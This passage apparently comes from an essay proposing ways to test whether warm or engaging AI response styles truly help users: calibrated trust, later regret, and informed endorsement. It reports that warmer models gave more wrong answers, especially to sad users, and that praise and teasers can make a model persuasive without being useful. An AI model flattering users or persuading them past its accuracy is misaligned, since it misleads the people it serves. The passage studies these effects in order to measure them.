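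To test for **calibrated trust**, developers need a set of answers whose accuracy they already know. People read the answers in either the old style or the new one and estimate how likely each is to be right. If the new style raises their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it has made the model more persuasive without making it more useful. The set should include answers to questions from people who say they are sad or state a false belief, since the warm models did worst on those.

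A developer could measure later regret by asking people to rate a response straight away and again a month later, once they know whether their business plan attracted customers or the difficult conversation with their sister went well. One person's regret proves little, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. But if people randomly assigned to a warmer style lower their ratings more often than the others, luck is an unlikely explanation.

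The last test is **informed endorsement**, in which people learn what a style does and then choose. It comes closest to the reflective preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. If the results of Ibrahim and colleagues held for a current product, the developer might tell users that the warmer setting gives about seven more wrong answers per hundred, and about twelve more when they mention that they're sad. Some people would still reasonably choose it for conversation and switch it off for medical questions. People who are already attached to a model may endorse anything it does, so the developer should also ask new users, and regular users who have spent time away from it.

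Telling people how a style works may also change its effect. Putting the answer first helps readers just as much once they know why the model does it. But praise means less to them once they know the model praises everyone, and a teaser is much less enticing once they know the model could have told them the rest right away.
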